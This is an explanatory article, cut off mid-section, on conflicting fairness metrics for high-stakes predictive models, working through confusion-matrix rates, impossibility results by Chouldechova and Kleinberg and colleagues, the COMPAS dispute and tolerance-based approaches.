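# Handling Conflicting Fairness Metrics When Deploying High-Stakes Predictive Models

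## What do fairness metrics measure?

Fairness metrics are statistics for comparing how a predictive model works for different groups of people, such as men and women or defendants of different races. They matter most where a decision can change someone's life. Judges consult predictive models before deciding whether to hold a defendant until trial. Banks use them to decide on loans, and public agencies use them to screen reports of child maltreatment and decide who may receive welfare. Researchers have proposed dozens of metrics, and a model that passes one will often fail another because groups usually differ in how common the predicted outcome is.

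### From score to action

A predictive model estimates something about a person that the organisation using it does not know. This may be a future event, such as whether an applicant will repay a loan, or a past event that has not been established, such as whether someone committed financial fraud. *Classification*, a chapter of Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan's textbook on fairness and machine learning, treats both alike. The developer fits the model to earlier cases with known outcomes, and the model then calculates a score for a new person from the information on file.

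The score may be a probability, such as a 30% chance of default, or a mark on some other scale. COMPAS, a tool for bail hearings in US courts, rates defendants from 1 to 10, as Raghavan describes in *What Should We Do when Our Ideas of Fairness Conflict?* (2024). Body mass index, which is weight divided by the square of height, is also a score, though it doesn't come from machine learning. A clinic that treated everyone above 30 as at risk of diabetes would be using 30 as a threshold, the score above which a model flags or selects a person. Because body mass index runs too high for tall people, the clinic's mistakes would affect some groups more than others.

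The right threshold depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. If a wrong yes is as bad as a wrong no, the best threshold on a probability is 50%. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan give the example of a lender who loses six times as much on a default as a repaid loan brings in. This lender breaks even when the chance of repayment is six in seven, and so should refuse anyone below about 86%. That threshold comes from the lender's gains and losses, not from the data, and someone who also counted the harm to refused applicants would choose a different one.

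An action follows the threshold, and it may be automatic or may be chosen by a person who sees the score. Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2018), in *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness*, point out that a judge can release a defendant, set bail or order supervision, but that researchers usually reduce the choice to "release or detain". They also reduce loan decisions to two options. This simplification makes the arithmetic possible but leaves out other options. An auditor can establish that a bank spreads its refusals evenly and still not know whether a longer loan at lower interest would have suited many of the refused applicants better.

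### The confusion matrix

Suppose a model has scored 1,000 people and the organisation using it later learns what happened to each of them. Half had the outcome the model was meant to predict. The model flagged 400 people, 300 of them correctly. Statisticians call a table of these predictions and outcomes a confusion matrix.

| | Has the outcome | Does not have it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model flags the person | 300 true positives | 100 false positives | 400 |
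| Model does not flag the person | 200 false negatives | 400 true negatives | 600 |
| Total | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |

All the usual rates come from dividing one number in this table by another.

| Rate | What it tells | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | Share of everyone who truly has the outcome | 500 / 1,000 | 50% |
| Selection rate | Share of everyone whom the model flags | 400 / 1,000 | 40% |
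| False positive rate | Among people without the outcome, the share wrongly flagged | 100 / 500 | 20% |
| False negative rate | Among people with the outcome, the share the model misses | 200 / 500 | 40% |
| True positive rate | One minus the false negative rate | 300 / 500 | 60% |
| Positive predictive value | Among people flagged, the share who truly have the outcome | 300 / 400 | 75% |
| False discovery rate | One minus the positive predictive value | 100 / 400 | 25% |
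| Negative predictive value | Among people not flagged, the share without the outcome | 400 / 600 | 67% |
| Accuracy | Share of everyone whom the model gets right | 700 / 1,000 | 70% |

The same errors can produce different rates, all of them correct, depending on the denominator. The 100 people whom this model wrongly flagged are a fifth of everyone without the outcome and a quarter of everyone flagged. A defendant who would never have reoffended has reason to care about the first figure, while a judge reading a flagged file has reason to care about the second.

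Raising the threshold makes the model flag fewer people, which tends to lower the false positive rate and raise the false negative rate. A confusion matrix therefore describes one model at one threshold.

The word "positive" causes much confusion because it can refer to a favorable or an unfavorable prediction. In hiring, a positive prediction usually means that the applicant looks suitable, so a false negative is a good candidate turned away. In a model of loan default, a positive prediction means that the borrower is likely to default, so a false positive is a sound borrower classified as a risk. Anyone reading a fairness report first has to find out which outcome it counts as positive.

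### Comparing groups

A group metric compares one of these rates across groups. The metrics differ in which members of each group the auditor counts: all of them, only those with the same true outcome, or only those with the same prediction. In the formulas below, P(X | Y) is the share of people with Y who also have X, and A and B are two groups.

Demographic parity counts everybody. It holds when the model flags or selects the same share of each group:

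P(flag | A) = P(flag | B)

Demographic parity requires a model to give both groups a favorable decision at the same rate, whatever their true outcomes. Mitchell and colleagues give several reasons why someone might want a metric that ignores outcomes. Release from jail benefits a defendant regardless of what the defendant would have done next. Nobody observes what a detained person would have done if released, so error rates may be unknowable even where detention rates are public. The recorded outcomes may also be unfair to one group.

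Demographic parity requires equal selection rates, but these can hide unequal care in how people are selected. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan imagine a company that hires from two groups at the same rate, but chooses diligently from one and carelessly from the other. The company satisfies demographic parity, but the carelessly chosen recruits perform worse, which gives their whole group a bad record. Totals can also mislead. *Common fairness metrics*, a guide to the open-source toolkit Fairlearn, cites the 1973 graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, where men were admitted at a higher rate overall. Of 85 departments, however, four showed bias against women and six showed bias against men. Women had applied more often to the most selective departments. An auditor can account for this by comparing applicants within each department, but such comparisons only help if the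 grouping doesn't itself reflect discrimination. An employer who wanted to discriminate could require unnecessary degrees, and a comparison among people with equal education would miss it.

Equalized odds compares people whose true outcomes are the same. It has two parts:

P(flag | outcome, A) = P(flag | outcome, B)

P(flag | no outcome, A) = P(flag | no outcome, B)

Equalized odds holds when the groups have equal false negative rates and equal false positive rates. It measures whether the model makes its mistakes equally often in each group. Equal opportunity requires only equal true positive rates, which makes sense where the main harm is turning away people who should have been approved. Mitchell and colleagues associate equalized odds with the viewpoint of the people being assessed, because it requires the same treatment for people who really are alike.

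That argument depends on knowing who really commits crimes, but courts record arrests. If the police are quicker to arrest members of one group for the same conduct, the data will overstate that group's offending, and error rates measured against arrests will be distorted even if they are equal across groups. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan suggest that where people cannot agree on an adequate outcome to predict, it may be right to suspend the use of such a model altogether.

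Predictive parity starts from the prediction and looks forward to the outcome:

P(outcome | flag, A) = P(outcome | flag, B)

Predictive parity requires positive predictive values to be equal across groups, meaning that flagged people in each group are equally likely to have the predicted outcome. This is closer to the viewpoint of the decision-maker, who has only the prediction to go on when deciding.

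Calibration within groups extends the idea from the flag to every value of the score:

P(outcome | score = s, A) = s, and likewise for B, at every score s

Calibration measures whether the model's percentages are accurate in each group. In Raghavan's example, a predicted risk of 15% must mean 15% for both white and Black defendants, rather than 17% for white defendants and 13% for Black defendants. Scores on a scale such as 1 to 10 can be tested the same way once someone has calculated the share of people at each score who had the outcome. Even when perfectly calibrated, a score of 15% describes everyone with that score collectively and does not show what any one of them will do.

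A calibrated score does not guarantee predictive parity once a threshold turns it into a yes or no. For example, with calibrated scores and a threshold of 50%, if everyone flagged in group A has a score of 60% and everyone flagged in group B has a score of 90%, the positive predictive values will be 60% and 90%.

Calibration is also the easiest of these properties to get without trying. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan trained a standard model to predict income from US census survey data for California, Texas and Florida, with no fairness adjustment. Its scores were close to calibrated for the three largest racial groups and for both sexes. Ordinary training tends to produce calibrated scores for each group as long as the model can tell, directly or through other data, which group a person belongs to. So a developer who reports good calibration has shown that the scores are sound, but probably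 did not have to change anything to achieve it.

The technical literature calls the three families independence, which includes demographic parity; separation, which includes equalized odds; and sufficiency, which includes predictive parity and calibration within groups.

None of these metrics can show why a gap exists. A lower acceptance rate for one group may result from a decision-maker's spite or from an inequality that arose long before anyone applied, and the metrics could be identical either way. Raghavan therefore treats them as diagnostic tools that are useful for catching bad behaviour but unsuited to certifying that a model is fair.

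### Fairness to individuals

Group metrics deal in averages, and an average can look fine while particular people get a raw deal. Individual fairness is the principle that similar people should receive similar treatment. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, gives the standard formulation, which Dwork and colleagues introduced:

D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y)

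Here x and y are two people, d measures how different they are in the ways that should count, M(x) and M(y) are the model's outputs for them, and D measures how far apart those outputs are. Two people's results may differ by no more than the people themselves differ in those ways. The hard part is defining d, because somebody has to decide, for example, how many years of work experience make up for a missing diploma, and there is no neutral source for the answer.

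Counterfactual fairness, which Kusner and colleagues proposed, is about one person in two imagined worlds. The model's prediction should stay the same if that person had belonged to another group:

prediction for U, with group set to a = prediction for U, with group set to a′

U stands for everything about the person that does not depend on the group. Changing the entry for race or sex in a database is generally not enough for this test, because the same person, had their race been different, might also have lived in another district and gone to another school. The auditor needs a causal diagram showing what affects what, and people can reasonably dispute nearly every arrow in it.

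Deleting race or sex from the data rarely makes a model blind to it. Many ordinary facts about a person are slightly correlated with group membership, and a model with enough of them can reconstruct the deleted attribute.

Most audits therefore rely on group metrics, largely for practical reasons. An auditor needs only the model's outputs, the recorded outcomes and each person's group. In *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning*, Benítez-Peña, Kolic and colleagues (2026) find that individual fairness remains uncommon in real deployments and attribute its historical neglect to the difficulty of specifying a similarity measure.

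### How close is close enough?

Two groups' rates are almost never exactly equal, so an organisation has to set a tolerance, the largest gap it will accept. *Assessing Predictive Models for Fairness Based on Activity-Space Patterns* (2026) gives the example of a five-percentage-point tolerance, under which rates of 60% and 56% pass but rates of 60% and 52% fail. The right tolerance depends on the application and on policy.

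Many people use one of two ready-made thresholds: a gap in selection rates below 0.1 (ten percentage points) or a selection-rate ratio of at least 0.8. Narla (2026) applies both in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* and explicitly describes them as research conventions. The 0.8 comes from the four-fifths rule, a US guideline on hiring that the federal employment regulator has proposed to rescind, as Maurer reported in *Disparate Impact Shift Puts HR in a Compliance ‘Gray Area’* (2026). Ferrara calls such fixed cut-offs "often arbitrary", and according to the Fairlearn guide, the four-fifths rule has no validity outside its original legal setting.

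A small calculation suggests they are right to be wary. Suppose the 1,000 people in the confusion matrix are one group, with a selection rate of 40%, and the model flags 31% of a second group. The gap of nine points passes, but the ratio of 31/40, or about 0.78, fails. If we instead compare the people the model does not flag, 60% of the first group and 69% of the second, the gap is still nine points, but the ratio is 60/69, or about 0.87, so the same model passes.

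Whether a low or high ratio indicates harm depends on what the model predicts. Narla divides a chosen group's rate by that of a fixed reference group, so the ratio can exceed one. In law school data, where the model predicts who will pass the bar exam, a ratio below 0.8 is bad for minority candidates. In lending data, where the model predicts default, a ratio above one indicates harm.

Equalized odds compares both false positive and false negative rates between groups, and Fairlearn's software returns the larger of the two gaps. If the false positive rates were 20% in the first group and 13% in the second, and the false negative rates were 40% and 42%, the gaps would be seven and two percentage points, and Fairlearn would return 0.07. That is under 0.1, but people without the outcome would still be about 50% more likely to be wrongly flagged if they belonged to the first group.

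## How can a model pass one fairness test and fail another?

A model usually passes one fairness test and fails another because the groups have different base rates. If 50% of one group and 20% of another actually have the predicted outcome, equalizing one metric across the groups generally makes another unequal. This happens even when the data are accurate and the developer has made no mistake.

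### An example with two groups

Suppose the 1,000 people in the confusion matrix above are group A, half of whom have the outcome. Group B also has 1,000 people, but only 200 of them have the outcome, a base rate of 20%. Suppose a model has a positive predictive value of 75% and a false negative rate of 40% in both groups. In group B, the model finds 120 of the 200 people with the outcome. Those 120 are three quarters of everyone it flags, so it also flags 40 people wrongly.

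In group B, the model wrongly flags 40 of the 800 people without the outcome, a false positive rate of 5%. In group A, it wrongly flags 100 of 500, a rate of 20%, so someone without the outcome is four times as likely to be flagged in group A as in group B. The model therefore fails a test of equalized odds, although it passes a test of predictive parity.

The developer could aim for equal error rates instead. Suppose a second model misses 40% of the people with the outcome and wrongly flags 10% of the people without it in each group. It still finds 300 people with the outcome in group A and 120 in group B, but it wrongly flags 50 people in A and 80 in B. The predictive values therefore differ even though the error rates are equal, because about 86% of the people flagged in A have the outcome, compared with 60% in B.

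| | First model, group A | First model, group B | Second model, group A | Second model, group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True positives | 300 | 120 | 300 | 120 |
| False positives | 100 | 40 | 50 | 80 |
| False negatives | 200 | 80 | 200 | 80 |
| True negatives | 400 | 760 | 450 | 720 |
| Positive predictive value | 75% | 75% | 86% | 60% |
| False negative rate | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| False positive rate | 20% | 5% | 10% | 10% |
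| Selection rate | 40% | 16% | 35% | 20% |

The second model's flags are wrong for one in seven flagged people in group A and four in ten in group B, so a reader would have good reason to trust them less in group B. Neither model comes close to demographic parity.

*Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments* (Berk, Heidari and colleagues, 2017) uses a hypothetical example to show that a model can have the same error rates for men and women while its predictions are not equally reliable for both. Of 1,000 women on parole, 500 fail on parole, and the model is wrong about 40% of the women who fail and 40% of those who succeed. For men, the example doubles the number who fail and keeps the number who succeed and both error rates the same. The share of predicted failures that turn out wrong is then 25% for men, compared with 40% for women, and the share of predicted successes that turn out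 wrong is 57% for men, compared with 40% for women. When the model is adjusted for men so that its predictions of success are as reliable as they are for women, the men's false negative rate drops to 20%, half the women's.

### Chouldechova's identity

One equation connects all these rates. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, derived it while studying tools that predict reoffending. Write p for a group's base rate, N for its size, and FPR, FNR and PPV for the false positive rate, false negative rate and positive predictive value. Then:

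true positives = N × p × (1 − FNR)

false positives = N × (1 − p) × FPR

The number of false positives for each true positive is (1 − PPV)/PPV. At 75%, for example, there is one false positive for every three true positives. Dividing the second line by the first therefore gives:

(1 − p) × FPR / (p × (1 − FNR)) = (1 − PPV)/PPV

Solving for the false positive rate gives Chouldechova's identity:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

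For the first model above, the false positive rate is 1 × 1/3 × 0.6 = 0.20 in group A and 1/4 × 1/3 × 0.6 = 0.05 in group B. Only the first factor, the odds of having the outcome, differs between the groups. Group A's odds are four times group B's, so its false positive rate is also four times as high.

The identity holds for any confusion matrix, however the model works. If two groups have different base rates and the same positive predictive value, their false positive rates, their false negative rates, or both must differ. The exception, which is rare in high-stakes decisions, is a model that never flags anyone wrongly. Its positive predictive value is 100% and its false positive rate is zero in every group, so its false negative rate can also be equal across groups.

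Chouldechova points out that a developer can still choose which of the three rates to leave unequal, but equalizing the other two can make the model miss many more people who have the outcome. Suppose the developer of the first model keeps both predictive values at 75% and lowers group A's false positive rate to group B's 5%. By the identity, group A's false negative rate would then be 85%. The model would flag 100 people in group A instead of 400, and would find only 75 of the 500 who have the outcome. Raising group B's false positive rate to 20% instead is impossible. The model would wrongly flag 160 people in group B, and to keep the predictive value at 75% it would need 480 true positives in a group where only 200 people have the outcome.

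### The same conflict in scores

A threshold throws away information, so one might hope that the conflict disappears if the organisation works with the scores themselves. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved that it doesn't. They consider three conditions:

- Calibration within groups, as defined above.
- Balance for the negative class: people without the outcome have the same average score in both groups.
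- Balance for the positive class: people with the outcome have the same average score in both groups.

The two balance conditions are versions of equal false positive rates and equal false negative rates that apply to scores rather than flags. Under the theorem, scores can meet all three conditions only if the two groups have equal base rates or the model predicts perfectly.

The proof is short. Take a group of N people, of whom a share p have the outcome. If the scores are calibrated, then the scores of all the people at 30% add up to the number of them who have the outcome, and the same holds at every other score. So the scores of the whole group add up to N × p. Now let x be the average score of people without the outcome and y the average score of people with it. Adding up the scores in this second way and dividing by N gives:

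(1 − p)x + py = p

which rearranges to:

x = p/(1 − p) × (1 − y)

The balance conditions require x and y to be the same in both groups. With the example's base rates, group A needs x = 1 − y and group B needs x = (1 − y)/4. Both can hold only if y = 1 and x = 0, which means the model predicts perfectly, giving a score of 100% to everyone with the outcome and 0% to everyone without it. If the model is any less certain, the requirements can't all be met. For instance, an average score of 70% among people with the outcome in both groups would force an average of 30% among people without it in group A and 7.5% in group B.

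When the base rates are equal, the two equations are the same, so a model can meet all three conditions, though it isn't guaranteed to. The simplest way to meet them is to give everyone the base rate as their score, which is useless for telling people apart.

The proof does not depend on how the scores were produced, so adding race or sex to the model, removing either one, or replacing the model with a person does not get around the theorem. Raghavan therefore argues in *What Should We Do when Our Ideas of Fairness Conflict?* that the difficulty lies in predicting risk at all rather than in using an algorithm to do it. A judge who estimates risk by instinct faces the same constraint, and the judge's estimates are harder to audit.

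A developer who insists on calibration can often still equalise one of the two averages. Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues (2017) show in *On Fairness and Calibration* that if the developer cannot improve the scores of the group with the larger errors, the only way to close the gap is to make the other group's scores less accurate. Their method picks members of that other group at random and replaces their scores with the group's base rate, and they prove that no other method does better. They still found this unsatisfactory, because in medicine or criminal justice it means discarding the model's individual predictions for randomly chosen people.

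### Demographic parity and equalized odds

Demographic parity ignores outcomes, so it may seem to be a separate matter from error rates. In fact a group's selection rate depends on its base rate and its error rates together. Write TPR for the true positive rate, which is 1 − FNR. The model selects people with the outcome at the rate TPR and people without it at the rate FPR, so:

selection rate = p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR

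Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026), in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*, apply this to a model that already has equal error rates. Subtracting one group's selection rate from the other's leaves:

gap in selection rates = (gap in base rates) × (TPR − FPR)

Demographic parity requires the gap in selection rates to be zero, so either the base rates must be equal or TPR must equal FPR. If TPR equals FPR, the model selects people with the outcome no more often than people without it, so it does no better than a lottery. For the second model in the example, the gap is 30 points × (60% − 10%) = 15 points, which is the difference between its selection rates of 35% and 20%.

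A more accurate model widens this gap in selection rates. A perfect model has a TPR of 100% and an FPR of zero, so it selects each group at exactly its base rate. That makes the gap as wide as it can be, even though perfect prediction resolves the conflict between calibration and balance.

Bargh and his co-authors illustrate the options with a bank that uses a model to decide which mortgage applications to examine further. A positive prediction means the bank expects the applicant to repay on time, so it is favorable to the applicant. The bank's applicants include 6,000 experienced workers, a third of whom repay on time, and 2,000 young workers, a tenth of whom do.

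| What the bank keeps equal | Share of repayers selected (experienced / young) | Share of non-repayers selected (experienced / young) | Share of all applicants selected (experienced / young) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything, by selecting at random | 30% / 30% | 30% / 30% | 30% / 30% |
| Both error rates | 70% / 70% | 30% / 30% | 43% / 34% |
| Selection rates, and the rate for repayers | 70% / 70% | 10% / 26% | 30% / 30% |
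| Selection rates, and the rate for non-repayers | 45% / 80% | 30% / 30% | 35% / 35% |

In the last row, both groups pass at the same rate, but an experienced worker who would have repaid has a 45% chance of passing, compared with 80% for a young worker who would have repaid. An auditor who looked only at selection rates would see nothing wrong here, but would object to the bank with equal error rates. Bargh and colleagues, at the research centre of the Dutch Ministry of Justice and Security, are concerned about this because the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights recommends comparing selection rates when assessing risk profiling and doesn't explicitly mention error rates. They want auditors to examine base rates before drawing conclusions from a comparison of selection rates.

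A model that makes yes-or-no decisions can satisfy both demographic parity and predictive parity. In the example, it could flag 160 people in each group and be right about 120 of them. The false negative rates would then be 76% in group A and 40% in group B, because group A has 500 actual positives and group B has 200. With calibrated scores, however, the average score in each group equals that group's base rate, so, as Kleinberg and colleagues note, two groups with different base rates can't have the same average score.

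### Separating the score from the decision

The theorems apply to a single output, either a score or a flag, but many systems produce both. *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (Reich and Vijaykumar, 2021) showed that such a system can have calibrated scores and equal error rates in the resulting decisions, even when the base rates differ.

A developer can turn the second model in the example into a system of this kind. The model flags 350 people in group A, of whom 300 have the outcome, so each gets a score of 86%. Of the 650 people it doesn't flag in group A, 200 have the outcome, so each gets 31%. In group B, the flagged people get 60% and the others get 10%. These four scores are calibrated within groups because each is the true share of people at that score who have the outcome. A decision-maker who applies a single threshold of 50% to everyone will flag exactly the people the second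 model flagged, with a false negative rate of 40% and a false positive rate of 10% in both groups.

This doesn't contradict Kleinberg's theorem, because the scores are still unbalanced. People without the outcome score 36% on average in group A and 15% in group B. But the decisions depend only on which side of 50% each score falls, so this imbalance doesn't affect them.

The arrangement works only for some thresholds. Reich and Vijaykumar prove that, for a threshold t, the flagged people in each group must have the outcome at a rate of at least t, and the people not flagged must have it at a rate below t. In the example, any threshold above 31% and up to 60% works. At 70%, the decision-maker would flag nobody in group B. More informative data widen the range of workable solutions, and deleting data narrows it.

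The example uses only two scores per group, which discards most of the information a good model can provide. Reich and Vijaykumar's algorithm searches for the most accurate scores that meet both conditions. When they applied it to COMPAS, the bail tool mentioned above, it removed the differences in error rates while keeping the scores calibrated. The predictive values remain unequal, though, as Chouldechova's identity requires. The method also assumes that the decision-maker applies the threshold mechanically, which Raghavan notes may not be permissible in practice. If a judge treats a score of 86% as more worrying than one of 60%, the imbalance in the scores would again affect the decisions.

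### The COMPAS dispute

Most of this mathematics grew out of a dispute about COMPAS. In May 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. Its maker, Northpointe (now Equivant), rejected the accusation. Both sides' calculations were correct and used data on the same defendants.

ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* sets out the method. Through a public records request, the journalists obtained the scores of everyone assessed in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014. They kept the people scored before trial and searched court and jail records for new arrests within two years. Northpointe labelled scores of 1 to 4 low, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. ProPublica counted medium and high scores together as a prediction of reoffending. Its published counts give these results for Black and white defendants:

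| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Base rate (new arrest within two years) | 51% | 39% |
| Selection rate (medium or high score) | 59% | 35% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Positive predictive value | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica drew attention to COMPAS's error rates. Among defendants with no new arrest, COMPAS had given a medium or high score to 805 of 1,795 Black defendants and 349 of 1,488 white defendants. Among defendants with a new arrest, it had given a low score to white defendants far more often than to Black defendants. Even when only high scores counted as predictions of reoffending, Black defendants were three times as likely as white defendants to receive a false high rating.

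Northpointe replied that ProPublica had chosen the wrong measure. It argued that COMPAS ranked defendants about equally well in both groups, which it called accuracy equity, and that a higher-risk rating was about equally reliable in both, which it called predictive parity. In an earlier study, the company had found that COMPAS ranked a randomly chosen reoffender above a randomly chosen non-reoffender 69% of the time for white defendants and 67% for Black defendants. The positive predictive values in ProPublica's own data were also close, at 63% for Black defendants and 59% for white defendants. Northpointe described the gap in error rates as "a natural consequence of using unbiased scoring rules" for groups whose scores are distributed differently. Other researchers supported the company by showing that the scores were well calibrated by race.

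ProPublica stood by its findings. It accepted that a group with more rearrests would have more people rated as higher risk, but pointed out that the gap between Black and white defendants was wider in COMPAS's ratings than in actual rearrests. The tool rated 59% of Black defendants as higher risk when 51% were rearrested, and 35% of white defendants when 39% were. The statistician Andrew Gelman told the journalists that the same system could be unbiased from the sentencing judge's viewpoint and biased from the defendant's.

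ProPublica divided the false positives by everyone with no new arrest, while Northpointe's argument depended on dividing them by everyone rated higher risk. The two rates are easy to confuse, and ProPublica did so in one place in its rejoinder, where it described 45% and 23% as shares of higher-risk defendants. Among defendants rated higher risk, 37% of Black defendants and 41% of white defendants actually had no new arrest, so by that measure COMPAS was wrong slightly more often about white defendants.

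The figures fit Chouldechova's identity, which gives a false positive rate of 1.06 × 0.59 × 0.72 = 0.45 for Black defendants and 0.65 × 0.69 × 0.52 = 0.23 for white defendants. Black defendants' higher odds of a new arrest and lower false negative rate both raise their false positive rate.

*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that a mistake in assembling ProPublica's two-year file had inflated the base rate, the share of people who reoffended. It was 45.1% in the file and 36.2% after a correction. The correction changes the predictive values but has little effect on the false positive and false negative rates that ProPublica's case mainly relied on.

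A gap in false positive rates can lead to longer sentences for one group. Chouldechova considers a rule that gives every defendant rated higher risk a long sentence and everyone else a short one. Among people who would not reoffend, the gap between the groups' average sentences then equals the gap in false positive rates multiplied by the difference between the long and short sentences. If the long sentence were ten months longer, Black defendants who would not reoffend would serve about two months more on average than white defendants who would not. Criminal records explain only part of the gap in false positive rates. Among defendants who did not reoffend, the odds of a higher-risk rating were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants, and still 1.7 times as high after she adjusted for age, sex, earlier offences and the seriousness of the charge.

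### How much was inevitable?

ProPublica covered the new theorems in a later article, *Bias in Criminal Risk Scores Is Mathematically Inevitable, Researchers Say*. The headline is true only in a narrow sense. With base rates of 51% and 39%, a tool as imperfect as COMPAS could not have had both equal predictive values and equal error rates. The theorems do not show that the false positive rates had to be 45% and 23%.

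We can check this with the identity. If COMPAS had kept its predictive values of 63% and 59% but had missed 48% of Black reoffenders, as it did of white reoffenders, the false positive rate for Black defendants would have been 33%. That is still above the 23% for white defendants, but the gap would have been about ten points rather than 21. COMPAS would also have missed several hundred more people who went on to have a new arrest. Chouldechova calculates that closing the gap entirely, with a predictive value of 59% for both groups, would have required the false negative rate for Black defendants to rise from 28% to around 70%.

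The theorems rule out gaps of exactly zero on every metric at once, but they still allow gaps small enough to fall within an organisation's tolerance. Chouldechova found that letting the predictive values differ by even a few points allows many more combinations of error rates. How small the gaps can all be at once depends on the base rates and on how well the model predicts. A developer who cites the theorems to excuse a large gap still has to show that a smaller one wasn't achievable.

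The theorems also take the recorded base rates as given. The COMPAS data record arrests, and police cleared only 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes, according to the FBI statistics that Chouldechova cites. Metrics calculated from those records will conflict whether the difference in base rates comes from behaviour or uneven policing.

Kleinberg and colleagues say they are not recommending how to resolve such conflicts. Their proof treats the three conditions alike, and Chouldechova's identity has no term for the harm of jailing someone who would not have reoffended or releasing someone who will reoffend. Choosing which gap to accept requires a judgment about those harms.

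## How far can the conflict be reduced?

The theorems rule out exact equality on every metric, but an organisation can often get close to equality on several at once. Developers can shrink the remaining gaps in several ways, each of which can leave some people worse off.

### Accepting a tolerance

In *The Possibility of Fairness*, Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2022) argue that practitioners rarely need exact equality. In their approach, an organisation sets a tolerance for each metric, then works out whether any model could stay within all of them.

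The simplest version uses a group's accuracy together with its two error rates. With p for the base rate, as before:

accuracy = 1 − p × FNR − (1 − p) × FPR

Comparing two groups gives what Bell and his co-authors call the governing equation. They solve it for group 1's false negative rate, but it is easier to read in this form:

accuracy gap = (base-rate gap) × (FPR₁ − FNR₁) − p₂ × (FNR gap) − (1 − p₂) × (FPR gap)

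Each gap is group 2's rate minus group 1's. (The published equation has the opposite sign on the accuracy gap, which makes no difference if the tolerance is the same in both directions.)

Suppose the base rates differ by 10 points. If the other three gaps must all be zero, the only models left are those whose false positive rate equals their false negative rate. If each gap may instead be up to five points either way, group 1's two error rates may differ by as much as (0.05 + 0.05)/0.10 = 1, or 100 points, so the tolerances rule out almost nothing. For a tolerance γ and a base-rate gap g, the share of all pairs of error rates that remain possible is:

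4γ/g − 4γ²/g²

With a five-point tolerance, this is 100% for a base-rate gap of 10 points, 75% for 20 points and 56% for 30 points.

Equal accuracy is an easier target than equal positive predictive values, which caused the conflict in the COMPAS dispute. No similarly simple formula exists for predictive values, but an example shows that equal predictive values can be accommodated too. Suppose 40% of group A and 30% of group B have the outcome, and each group has 1,000 people.

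| | Group A | Group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| True positives | 280 | 195 | |
| False positives | 120 | 105 | |
| False positive rate | 20% | 15% | 5 points |
| False negative rate | 30% | 35% | 5 points |
| Positive predictive value | 70% | 65% | 5 points |
| Accuracy | 76% | 79% | 3 points |

This model is just within a five-point tolerance on every metric in the table. The same tolerance is too small for the earlier example, where the base rates were 50% in group A and 20% in group B. The first model in that example had a false positive rate of 20%, a false negative rate of 40% and a predictive value of 75% in group A. Even if group B had the lowest error rates the tolerance allows, 15% and 35%, its predictive value would be only 52%.

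To see how general this is, Bell and his co-authors rounded every rate to a whole percentage and counted by computer the combinations that fit. With a five-point tolerance, they found many as long as the base rates differed by less than 20 points. They found more when the base rates were near 50% and when the predictive value was high. They found fewer when they divided people into smaller groups, for example by race and sex together, because the base rates of smaller groups are usually further apart.

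### Fair selections in real data

Bell and colleagues also tested five real datasets, covering Ukrainian school exams, Portuguese pupils, Taiwanese borrowers, Bangladeshi diabetes patients and respondents to a US census survey. They paired each outcome with an attribute such as sex or race, which gave 32 cases. For each case, they used an optimisation program to search for a set of people to select whose false positive rates, false negative rates and predictive values were all within tolerance. The set had to fill a fixed number of places, and 30% of the people in it had to be false positives, to imitate an imperfect model.

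In only 3 of the 32 cases did no number of places work. These four cases show how much the base rates matter:

| Outcome and groups | Base rates | Share of people selected for which a fair set exists |
|---|---|---|
| Travel time, by race | 49% to 69% | 5% to 55% |
| Diabetes, by sex | 45% and 90% | 5% to 10% |
| German exam, urban and rural | 9% and 27% | None |
| Ukrainian exam, by sex | 4% and 11% | None |

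The Ukrainian exam failed even though the base rates differed by only six percentage points, because one group's rate was two and a half times the other's. Models that predict rare outcomes, as many high-stakes models do, may have the same problem.

A fair selection can be easier to find when there are few places. If scores are calibrated, selecting only the highest-scoring people raises the predictive value, which leaves more room to satisfy the other metrics. But part of the effect arises only because selecting few people keeps the false positive rate low, which limits how much it can differ between groups. If a clinic selects 5% of the people in the diabetes data and 30% of those selected are false positives, the overall false positive rate is below 4%, so there is little room for a five-point gap whatever the clinic does.

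Than (2026) warns in *No-Free-Fairness* that absolute gaps can hide disproportionate harm when rates are low. Suppose a much better model is used for group A, with a base rate of 50%, and group B, with a base rate of 20%. It wrongly flags 6% of people without the outcome in group A and 1% in group B, and it misses 30% of people with the outcome in both groups. The predictive values are 92% and 95%, so every gap is within five percentage points. Yet a person without the outcome is six times as likely to be flagged in group A as in group B. An organisation that sets a tolerance in percentage points should therefore check the ratio as well.

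A larger limitation of the experiments is that the optimisation program used people's actual outcomes, which a real model does not have when it makes predictions. The experiments showed that fair selections exist, but Bell and his co-authors leave open how to train a model that finds them.

Their results are also consistent with the original theorems. As Bell and his co-authors summarise it, Kleinberg and colleagues had proved that approximate versions of their conditions can hold together only if base rates are approximately equal or prediction is approximately perfect. A 10-point difference in base rates is small enough when the tolerance is five points, but a 30-point difference generally isn't unless the model is very accurate.

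### Which definitions can hold exactly?

Some organisations may still want exact equality on a few metrics. *Maximal Combinations of Fairness Definitions* (Defrance and De Bie, 2025) works out which combinations of seven fairness definitions can hold together when base rates differ. The definitions are demographic parity, predictive parity, and equality of true positive rates, false positive rates, accuracy, the share of unflagged people who have the outcome, and the ratio of false negatives to false positives.

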